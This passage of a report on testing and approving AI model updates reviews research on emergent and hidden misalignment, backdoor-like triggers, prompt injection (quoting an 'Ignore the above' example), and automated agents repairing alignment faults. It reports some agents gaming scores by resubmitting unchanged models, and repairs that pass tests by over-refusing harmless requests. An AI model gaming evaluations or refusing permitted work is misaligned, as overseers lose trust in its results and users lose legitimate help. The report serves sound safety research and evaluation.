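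Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured the same problem on real and synthetic prediction tasks, including 12 clinical ones. Under the simplest rule, the developer picks the change that scores best on validation data and accepts it if it scores better there than the current model. Across five collections of tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates did not improve the model on separate data that Sunaryono had set aside. These false improvements were most common among small gains, making up between 38% and 64% of accepted updates that gained half a point or less on the validation data, compared with at most 4% of those that gained more than 2 points.

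Sunaryono's stricter rule splits the data into three parts, selects a change using two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It accepts an update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. At most 1.7% of the updates it accepted were false improvements. The study is a single-author preprint about fairly small prediction models, and it counts a tie as a false improvement. Its rates therefore don't carry over to chatbot safety tests, but the pattern probably does, because it comes from picking winners by noisy scores.

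### Showing that a loss is small

A developer can ask whether a test has detected harm or whether it has ruled out more than a permitted amount. The first question is easier to pass with a bad test, as with China's rule on statistically significant changes to medical devices. Zhang and colleagues put the two rules side by side. Let D be the measured change in performance, s its standard error (the typical size of its random error) and m the non-inferiority margin:

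- no detected harm: release if D + 1.64s is at least −m
- non-inferiority: release if D − 1.64s is at least −m

Random error counts in the candidate's favour under the first rule and against it under the second. If the candidate's true loss is 20 points, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points, the first rule releases it 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time.

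Testing many groups of users makes the no-detected-harm rule worse. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a candidate lost 2.2 points in one of 32 groups, slightly more than the 2-point margin allowed. The no-detected-harm rule released it in 99.7% of trials, because the rule required stronger evidence of harm in each group to limit false alarms across all 32. The non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. Most of these releases would have done little extra damage, but a developer who sets a limit presumably wants the test to enforce it.

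The non-inferiority rule does not need a stricter threshold for each extra group. A candidate must pass in every group, so a bad candidate can be accepted only if it passes in the group where it is bad. However, each extra group raises the chance of a false alarm. If a sound candidate has a 95% chance of passing in each of 32 groups, and the results are independent, it passes in all of them only 19% of the time.

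Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on small models that read handwritten digits. It rejected every candidate and kept the current model, even in a second experiment where the candidates were slightly more accurate on average. They had only 35 to 37 test examples of each digit and a margin of 3 points. Under their cautious formula, a candidate that scored the same as the current model would have needed about 6,700 examples of each digit to pass. More efficient statistical methods need fewer examples, but a small safety test with a tight margin may still reject nearly every candidate.

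### How permitted losses add up

A margin limits the loss from one update. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked what happens over a long series of updates. They were responding to an early FDA proposal for plans like those manufacturers now use.

They define a new version as an acceptable update if it is worse than the old one by no more than the margin on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose the measures are sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients the software correctly clears), and the margin is 5 points for both. If the old version scores 85% and 80%, a new one with 82% and 84% is acceptable. A version with 79% and 90% is not, because it loses 6 points of sensitivity. A version with 83% and 79% is also unacceptable, because it improves on neither measure.

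Suppose each update loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the measure that loses points alternates. Every update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after two updates both measures are down 1.25 points, and after ten they are down 6.25, which is more than the margin. Statisticians first described this gradual decline in drug trials, where each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved.

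Testing every candidate against the first approved version prevents this decline, but it still allows later improvements to be lost. If updates have raised sensitivity from 80% to 90%, a manufacturer could lose all 10 points and still match the original. OpenAI's October update to GPT-6 Luna followed a similar pattern on factual errors.

The FDA's combination of both comparisons is better than either alone, but it can still miss a gradual decline. With a margin of 3 points in both comparisons, software that has improved from 80% to 90% could lose 2 points in each of six updates and end at 78%. Every version would pass, because each would be within 3 points of its predecessor and of the original. A manufacturer can catch this decline by testing candidates against every version it has approved, including the best one. Zhang and colleagues suggest another option, a cumulative budget that limits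 the total loss across all updates. If the limit is 3 points and the first update loses 2, the remaining updates can lose only 1 point in total.

### Two error rates and the policies that control them

Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new version is an unacceptable update to any version approved earlier. This definition counts gradual decline as an error, along with ordinary false passes.

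Their first error rate is the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, such as the last 15 months. In the simulations they limited it to 0.2, so the chance of one or more bad approvals in any window is at most 20%. The policy that enforces this limit tests each candidate against the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Each candidate uses part of the 0.2 error budget. If the manufacturer spread the budget evenly over 15 monthly candidates, each could have about a 1.3% chance of a bad approval. Once a candidate's test drops out of the window, its share becomes available again.

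The second error rate suits a manufacturer that improves its product quickly. It is the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of benchmarks, where a benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark. The limit on bad approvals therefore rises with the number of proven improvements, so a manufacturer expecting three benchmarks in a window could have up to 0.8 expected bad approvals if the error rate is limited to 0.2. The policy that uses this rate also limits the rate of mistaken benchmarks. Feng and colleagues counted benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two equally good versions.

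The second policy is more forgiving, perhaps too forgiving for safety. A manufacturer that has made its software much better at detecting strokes should still not be allowed to release a bad update that misses them. I would use the second policy for ordinary performance and keep the first policy, or a fixed safety floor, for serious harm.

### Bad and beneficial approvals in the simulations

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 5 points. In one simulation, the manufacturer proposed the slowly worsening versions described above. In another, its proposals improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In a third, every proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures. The table gives sensitivity; the results for specificity were similar.

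| Policy | Worsening proposals: updates approved | Worsening proposals: final sensitivity | Rising and falling proposals: final sensitivity | Improving proposals: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | All | Useless model | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Test against the first version | 1.2 | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Test against the latest version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
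| Limit the number of bad approvals | 1.0 | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Limit the ratio of bad approvals to benchmarks | 0.9 | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Testing against the latest version did slightly best when proposals alternately improved and worsened, but lost 7 points when they slowly worsened. Testing against the first version led to up to 6.3 bad approvals in one window when the software had improved and then declined. The two policies with error limits avoided both problems and made no bad approvals in 50 runs of each simulation. By the rule of thumb, those runs alone would only put the chance of a bad approval in a run below about 6%, but Feng and colleagues also proved the limits mathematically.

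The protection delays improvements. When every proposal was a real improvement, limiting the number of bad approvals gave an average sensitivity 3.7 points below approving everything, because patients waited longer for better software. Average sensitivity was also 1.8 points below that of the unprotected policy of testing against the latest version. When the software learned from accumulating data and improved more slowly, most of the policies ended at about the same level, since a small improvement that fails the test one month can grow into one that passes later. I think slower improvement is acceptable for software whose decline could go unnoticed for years.

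### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the patient population stays the same over time, and that new monitoring data represent this population and include correct diagnoses. Chatbot developers cannot easily meet either condition, because people keep finding new uses for a chatbot and nobody labels most of its answers as safe or harmful.

The policy failed when Feng and colleagues let the population change so that the better of two versions kept switching. The manufacturer ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% if it had kept the first version. The policy had approved versions based on data that no longer applied.

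The theory also assumes that the manufacturer never returns to an older version, so it gives no guidance on when to roll back, which is a serious limitation for a graded rule. If monitoring suggests that an approved version is bad, the decision to replace it is another test, and the error budget does not cover its false alarms. A developer that tests a sound version every month with a 5% false alarm rate, and rolls back whenever it fails, has a 46% chance of at least one needless rollback in a year. The older version may also no longer suit current patients, so the developer has to test it on recent data.

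Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, while the manufacturer uses one of their automatic policies for quick updates in between.

### When the population changes

Keeping a version unchanged is not safe either, because its performance can fall as patients, treatments or uses change. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, added another option, a form of restriction in which the software can decline to make a prediction and refer the patient to a human expert. Each referral has a fixed cost, which the developer must know in advance.

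Feng's method runs several approval strategies side by side. One approves everything, one always refers patients, and the others test candidates with varying caution. All start with equal weight, and after each batch of new data, weight shifts from strategies that did badly to those that did well. With a typical setting from the simulations, a strategy whose average penalty for errors was 0.2 lower than another's would have about 1.4 times its weight after one round and 25 times after ten. The method therefore becomes more cautious when updates keep performing poorly and quicker to approve when they keep performing well.

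Feng proves that the average cost stays below the referral cost plus a chosen margin, provided the population changes by only a limited amount at each step. The guarantee is fairly loose, since the margin in the simulations was 60% of the referral cost, so the average cost could be well above that of always asking an expert. It also covers only the average, so the cost in a single month could exceed the bound.

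Feng's method did reasonably well on real records. In predicting deaths in intensive care, an unchanged model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. Approving every update without testing gave an average loss of 0.075, compared with about 0.08 for Feng's method. Approving everything did better because the updates happened to be good, which nobody could have known at the start.

### A guarantee for unlimited updates

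Sun and colleagues limit the chance that any bad update passes during the analyst's whole life, however many updates its developer proposes. If every update faced a test with the same 5% chance of a false pass, and all the updates were bad, the chance that at least one passed would be 92% after 50 updates. Sun and colleagues instead reduce the permitted chance with each update, in proportion to 1 divided by the square of the update's number. With a lifetime limit of 0.5%, the first update is allowed a chance of about 0.3%, the second 0.08% and the tenth 0.003%. These chances never add up to more than 0.5%.

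The shrinking budget would normally make later updates very hard to approve. Sun and colleagues avoid this by testing each version on newly simulated data, which is easy to generate. By their formula, the tenth update needs at most about 70% more simulated datasets than the first.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates to each of two analysts, in 20 separate runs. One analyst decided whether a drug was equivalent to a reference product, and the other whether a new shopping feature had increased purchases. The target was to accept at most 5% of false claims. Without validation, this rate reached 9.8% for the first analyst and 18.3% for the second. With validation, it stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%, respectively, and the analysts kept 82% and 96% of the ability to recognise true claims that the best valid updates would have given them.

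The result depends on simulations in which the right answer is known, and the guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. Statisticians can easily simulate drug trials in which the two products differ. Developers can also generate new harmful requests for a chatbot, but someone still has to judge the answers, and simulated users may not resemble real ones.

### When retraining is worth its cost

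Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) object in *When to retrain a machine learning model* that the statistical alarms many companies use to trigger retraining detect changes in incoming data but ignore what retraining costs. Suppose a bank checks 100,000 transactions a month, each mistake costs $10, and retraining would reduce mistakes from 5% to 4%, saving $10,000 a month. The alarm would give the same signal whether retraining cost $6,000 or $60,000. The bank should retrain at once if it costs $6,000, but at $60,000 retraining would pay off only after six months, and by then the data may have changed again.

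Regol and colleagues look for the retraining schedule with the lowest combined cost of retraining and mistakes. They also give an upper limit of T − √(a/L) on the best number of retrainings over T periods. Here a is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong, and L is the most that one period's newer training data can change the error rate. For the bank, a is $60,000 divided by $1 million, or 0.06. If a month of newer data changes the error rate by at most 0.04 percentage points, the limit for a year is below zero, so the bank should not retrain at all.

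When retraining might be worthwhile, the forecasting method predicts how accurate the current model and a retrained one would be in later periods. It recommends retraining only if this looks cheaper on a pessimistic forecast. On electricity price data, one common alarm led to an average of one retraining, whether retraining was expensive or cheap. With perfect foresight, the best number was zero when retraining was expensive and 5.6 when it was cheap. The forecasting method retrained 0.1 and 2.5 times, respectively. It had the lowest total cost of the practical methods on six of seven datasets. An older method did slightly better on the seventh, which covered flight delays.

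False alarms in later safety tests add to the cost of retraining. If a retrained model must pass 20 independent tests with a 5% false alarm rate each, and any failure sends it back for retraining, the bank will train 2.8 sound models on average for each one it releases. At $60,000 per retraining, each released model costs about $170,000. A larger retest on fresh cases is usually far cheaper, so a developer should confirm a failure before retraining and keep the candidate unreleased until then.

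The method of Regol and colleagues works best for mistakes whose cost can be measured in money. A developer could apply it to dangerous answers by assigning each one a cost, but would then keep a harmful model in use whenever retraining was expensive enough. The developer should therefore check the safety floor first and, if the released version falls below it, immediately restrict that version, roll it back or withdraw it. The cost calculation should be used only to decide whether to retrain afterwards.

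## Whether narrow repairs and retraining remove the fault

Neither a cheap repair nor an expensive retraining is worth its price if the fault survives it. The case for a narrow correction rests on four premises:

1. The developer knows what caused the fault.
2. The correction reaches that cause.
3. The correction changes little else.
4. If any of the first three is false, the tests that the developer reruns will show it.

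The quality of the tests matters most. A developer with good tests can guess at the cause of a fault, find that the correction failed, and try another before release. With poor tests, the developer releases a faulty version believing it is fixed. Experiments with language models since 2025 show that a small correction can be surprisingly effective, but that ordinary tests often miss the faults that remain.

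### Causes that look nothing like the symptoms

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. This effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds, is called emergent misalignment.

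*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics. One copy of GPT-4o was trained only on 6,000 examples of wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct advice did not give such answers. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, and a reviewer is less likely to notice it.

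A developer who sees only the symptom would have trouble finding the cause, because they would search the training data for texts about crime rather than for bad instructions on an ordinary task such as changing brake pads.

Wang and colleagues found part of the mechanism. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features. Theirs had 2.1 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and it was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made bad answers rarer. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the feature changed the behaviour. But Wang and colleagues admit that this was a fairly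 easy case. They already knew which behaviour to look for, had prompts that reliably produced it, and were comparing two models separated by only a brief period of training.

Researchers still disagree about the full explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the responsible features to web documents about villains and domination. Further training on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers derived from the same content did. A developer who traced a fault to such documents and deleted them therefore could not be confident that the cause was gone.

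### Repair with 120 examples

The same OpenAI experiments produced the most encouraging result for narrow corrections. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct code. After about 120 examples, misaligned answers fell to 0.1% on their main test, and the only one left was ambiguous. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. Neither correction required training against each bad behaviour separately.

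These figures make the repair look more complete than it was. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to normal by the end of the extra training. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with good code. The health advice had mostly suppressed the fault's spread to other subjects and did less to correct the fault itself. Wang and colleagues say that light training may not reverse other kinds of misalignment.

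### Faults that return in the right context

Dubiński and colleagues retrained a similarly misaligned GPT-4o on a much larger set, 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Afterwards it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as Python code, the rate of misaligned answers rose tenfold, to 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave none under the same prompt.

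A rate of 0.41% is far below the spoiled model's, but a test is likely to find the remaining fault only if it includes enough code-like prompts. With 500 code-like prompts, a developer would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. If only 10 of the 500 looked like code, the chance would be 4%.

Mixing good and bad examples in one round of training hid much more of the misalignment. A GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time with the code-like prompt. In another experiment, the training data contained recipes that were poisonous only if they included fish. The model behaved normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness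 did not change.

Earlier research had already shown that safety training can leave a hidden behaviour in place, ready to return in particular contexts.

A developer who tries to repair a fault by adding an instruction to the system prompt may bring the fault out instead. Some developers use "inoculation", which means adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, among about 3,000 harmless examples, and inoculated it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. But the inoculated models made the claim at substantial rates when the system prompt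 said "Never adopt any unexpected characters", apparently because it resembled the training instruction. In a similar experiment with insecure code, models gave misaligned answers under the prompt "You are a direct, honest assistant".

All these models had learned from deliberately bad data, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often a commercial model has a hidden fault of this kind. They show, however, that a developer cannot rule one out by rerunning the standard questions. Bad examples or flawed rewards in a commercial training run would also be mixed with a large amount of good material, and the fault was hardest to see in models trained on such a mix.

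### Ten faults and an automated repair team

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the largest experiment on narrow corrections, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to repair ten faults, one at a time, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. For each fault, they kept one test hidden from the agents.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | What was new in the unseen test |
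|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback from the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | A different family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Does covert or harmful things for needless advantage | New text-based games |
| Deception | States something it "privately knows" to be false | A different incentive to deceive |
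| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Cases under a different regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | Adventure games with ethical choices |
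| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on a fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but not the test questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model.

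The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, so raising a model from 60% to 80% would score 50%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and then takes a root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This is a good rule for judging a repair, because a fault that survives in one form has not been removed.

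The agents mostly refined published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In one version, the model answers a neutrally worded question, then learns to give the same answer when the user first states a wrong belief. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with an edit to the internal direction that controls refusal. In 63% of all methods, they also added something to keep the model close to its original behaviour, such as a batch of ordinary instructions.

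The methods worked on all ten faults, closing between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work or hold fellowships. For every fault, the top-scoring method also did better than the untrained model in the unseen test. The methods still helped when Chen and colleagues applied them to models up to 4.7 times larger.

A further check with a tool called Petri gave more mixed results. In Petri, one AI model plays a user over several turns and invents new situations, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The best method for prompt injection lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1. The best method for deception had closed over 80% of the gap on its benchmarks, but lowered the Petri score only from 7.5 to about 5.7. Petri is a strict test, because a single bad turn determines the score for the whole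 conversation. Even so, a developer who announced that it had removed 80% of the deception would be misleading its users.

The paper's first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better.

### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had each written a paper on one of the ten faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

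The size of the agents' lead depends on the comparison. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals 20% on average, but that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The humans also submitted one idea without seeing any results and could not adjust it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and do not treat this as a direct comparison. Agents did about as well in new runs that started from the human ideas as when they chose their own starting point, so their advantage probably came more from quick, repeated trials than from better ideas.

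An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a developer can now try a hundred corrections where it used to try two or three, and it will be tempted to release whichever scores best. Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by some of the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours and with roughly 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version. This result covers only the ten faults. They also did not test whether any of their repairs survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model goes through when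 its developer keeps updating it.

### When a model learns the test

The most useful result for change control is in an appendix, where Chen and colleagues repeated the work on prompt injection but let a team of agents improve scores on only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other, where the trained model did worse than before.

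This differs from a filter that recognises three particular prompts, because the model had learned the style of the test. The agents had never seen the test questions, so the model had not memorised them, and fresh questions of the same type would not have exposed the problem. Suppose every test case puts the hidden instruction in a block of text that begins "Ignore the above". Training on similar cases can teach the model to disregard such blocks, but it may still obey a politely worded instruction in the footer of an email. The developer would see the model pass a test it had previously failed and conclude that it resists hidden instructions.

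A larger trial on jailbreaks gave the same result. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark, and every team made progress on its own benchmark. Each team's best method made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks the team had not worked on.

A model can also pass by refusing more requests. On one of these jailbreak benchmarks, the methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the acceptable methods. One model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%, but it would get an excellent score on a test containing only harmful requests.

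### Side effects of the repair

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, its arithmetic or its ability to follow instructions. The repairs mostly preserved general knowledge. All ten made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. One repair, for reward hacking, also lowered the arithmetic score by 10 points.

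These models still passed because the tests had only 200 to 300 questions each, so a loss had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as significant. This is the rule that looks for detected harm, which is always weak when the test is small. Any one loss could be chance, but all ten scores fell, which would rarely happen by chance. Chen and colleagues say their check rules out a collapse but does not certify that the model is unchanged. A non-inferiority margin of 5 points would have failed at least half of the repairs.

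When the researchers repaired ten faults together in two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, they set a stricter limit on refusals. A repaired model was not allowed to refuse measurably more harmless requests than the original. In the 32-billion-weight model, the best method that met this condition closed 13% of the gap on self-harm. The highest-scoring method overall closed 58%, but its score for needless refusals rose from 1.01 to 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10. A model could average 1.87 by getting the worst possible score in about one conversation in ten. Some developers of a service for vulnerable people might accept that increase for so large a gain. They should decide before they see the results, because afterwards the increase will seem minor.

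Other narrow methods have side effects too. Activation steering adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its weights. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others, using 67 behaviours in three open models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, meaning that steering one behaviour might change a second but not the reverse. They were also largely predictable from the unsteered model, so a developer could use forecasts to choose which extra tests to run.

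Model editing changes a small set of weights to alter a single fact. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a model edited with facts such as the capital of Albania. The edited model often brought up Albanian or Soviet politics and described entertainers as political figures. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional benchmark, which compares how strongly a model favours "Yes" or "No", showed almost no change. The researchers found the side effects only by comparing free-form answers from the original and edited models.

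Edits can also weaken a model's refusals in an unfamiliar format. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that editing some older models widened the gap between their rates of harmful answers in pseudocode and in plain text. Developers who retest only in plain text would underestimate the damage.

*PatchBench* (2026), a new benchmark, starts from 400 cases in which a model gave harmful help. It tests whether the repaired model also refuses close variants of the request, such as paraphrases and translations, and whether it still answers harmless requests that use similar words. For example, if a model has explained how to poison a neighbour's dog, the developer should check that the repaired model refuses the same request in Spanish but still says which foods are poisonous to dogs.

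Repairs that each do little damage may do a lot together. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this by applying 100 edits to the same model without restoring the original, and checking both the earlier repairs and the model's general performance after 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 edits. Developers who patch a chatbot every week could do the same, comparing the patched chatbot with the version from before the first patch.

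### Retraining as a new draw

Retraining has to meet the same four premises. It reaches the cause only if the developer has removed the bad data or the bad reward. A partial clean-up may make the fault harder to detect. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment in models whose training data contained only 5% insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that the feature for questionable characters became more active at about the same percentage, well before their ordinary tests showed anything wrong. If the fault lies in an earlier stage that the developer does not repeat, retraining leaves it in place. OpenAI takes that risk with the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra.

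Retraining fails the third premise by design, because it changes everything that the repeated stage affects. Part of that change is random, because each run starts with a random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, measured how much results vary when the same training recipe is repeated. They trained models to detect whether an answer to a question was invented, using 36 recipes, each a combination of base model, data, settings and software. They ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs in total, and required a balanced accuracy of at least 70%, where guessing would score 50%. With one recipe, most runs scored about 97%, but 12 of the 59 missed the requirement, and several of those were hardly better than guessing. The average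 for that recipe was 88%, but almost none of the models scored that.

A recipe's average result is weak evidence of how its next run will turn out. Of the 27 recipes whose average met the requirement, 15 produced a failed model more than one time in ten. A single successful run is even weaker evidence. To claim with 90% confidence that a recipe fails at most one time in ten, a developer needs 22 runs without a failure.

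A good record does not carry over to new data either. One recipe never failed in 59 runs on questions and answers, but when Choi and colleagues applied the same training procedure to dialogue, 20 of 29 runs failed. Repeating the old recipe would risk reproducing the fault, so a developer who retrains to remove it has to change the data, the rewards or the settings, and the new recipe then has no record.

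These were detectors, most of them small by current standards, and a model that does no better than guessing is easy to catch. Chatbots may vary less in overall quality, but the experiments on inoculated GPT-4.1 suggest that they can vary widely in a hidden fault. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies with different seeds, and inoculation failed outright in one. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the other nine never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

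No company can train a frontier model 59 times to find out how often it goes wrong. It can instead test each retrained model in full, without relying on earlier results, and include tests for faults that the previous version never had. For smaller models, counting failed training runs is practical. Choi and colleagues needed less than 7 minutes of computing for 59 runs of their smallest model and 2.6 hours for the largest. They suggest that a regulator that approves plans for future retraining, as the FDA does for medical devices, could ask for such a count. The regulator could use it to estimate how often to expect a failure, but the manufacturer would still have to test every version it wanted to release.

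### Which tests to rerun

The right set of tests depends on how far the effects of a change can spread.

| Change | Tests to rerun | Why |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The failed cases, new variants, similar harmless requests, and the whole safety suite under the new prompt | The prompt acts on every answer and can bring out a fault in the weights |
| Filter | Known harmful and harmless cases in several formats and languages, through the complete system | The model is the same, but the filter may block too much or nothing |
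| Small weight change, edit or steering | All of the above, plus capability tests, free-form comparison with the old version, and prompts that resemble the training data | Effects can appear in unrelated subjects or only in certain contexts |
| Retraining | Everything, on every run, including tests for faults repaired long ago | Each run is a new model |

The entry for system prompts requires a run of the full suite, which may seem too strict for a prompt that reads as harmless, such as "You are a direct, honest assistant." Running the suite takes far less time than training, so the added work is modest. In an emergency, a developer can deploy the new prompt first and run the full suite within hours, provided that it restricts or rolls back the system if the system fails.

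A filter change needs the shortest list of tests because it cannot alter what the model writes. But many filters are small trained models, of the kind that Choi and colleagues studied, and a filter from a failed training run may flag nothing. The logs would then look the same as on a day when there was nothing to flag. The developer should therefore always include cases that the filter ought to block, and run them through the whole system in case something bypasses a working filter. If the system is an agent, the tests should also cover what it does after the filter blocks one of its actions.

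When a repair changes the model's weights, at least one test of the repaired fault should differ in form from anything used to make the repair. The developer should keep that test hidden from the people or agents making the repair, like any other cases reserved for the release decision. The test that the model originally failed should stay in the suite permanently, because the next round of training may undo the repair.

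## An experiment on restricting and rolling back robot upgrades

Even a full set of tests will miss some faults, so a developer needs a reliable way to restore the earlier version. Z.ai and OpenAI report that they can roll back a model, but they don't report how often rollbacks succeed. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how often rollbacks succeeded for upgrades to a robot arm.

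The arm is simulated in PyBullet, a physics simulator. It has three skills: grasping an object, aligning it with a target such as a slot, and putting it down in the right place. Each skill is a separate software module with its own version history. An upgrade replaces one module, while the planner that chooses between the skills stays the same. Qin and colleagues made both good upgrades and deliberately faulty ones, and compared three systems. One never upgraded, one installed every upgrade immediately, and a "governed" one checked upgrades before installing them and could restrict them or roll them back afterwards.

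### Four checks and two trials

The governed system scores each candidate on four checks, with a maximum of 1 for each.

| Check | What it covers | Minimum score | If the candidate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Whether the rest of the system can still call the module | 0.95 | Rejection |
| Policy | Whether the existing safety rules cover everything the module may now do | 0.90 | Rejection or human review |
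| Behaviour | Changes in success, speed, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries | 0.85 | No progress beyond isolated testing |
| Recovery | Whether the system can stop safely, recognise a failure and reload the old version | 0.80 | Isolated testing or human review |

The recovery check matters because an upgrade can perform better and still be harder to undo. In the paper's example, a new grasping module grips 40% harder and skips the gripper alignment check. It succeeds more often, and every grasp stays within the force limit. But the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check, so the system is less able to recover from a failure.

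The first trial runs the candidate in isolation, on ordinary tasks and then with added noise, delays or missing tools. In the second, called shadow deployment, the candidate receives the same inputs as the active version, but only the active version controls the arm. Shadow deployment found 40% of the faults detected in the two trials, including all the cases of unstable retrying, which the isolated trial had missed.

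The system activates a candidate if all four scores are acceptable and its behaviour in the shadow trial stayed close enough to the active version's. If recovery looks fragile, or the setting requires more caution, the system activates the candidate only conditionally. In a workspace shared with people, a person must approve the riskier activations.

After activation, a monitor tracks task success, rule warnings, anomalies and interventions. Depending on the results, the system lets the new version continue, restricts it, escalates the problem or rolls the version back. A restricted version either runs only in lower-risk settings or goes back to testing. This is a graded trigger, but the paper does not give the monitor's threshold values. Qin and colleagues set all their thresholds using only two good and two faulty candidates for each skill.

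### What the governed system gained

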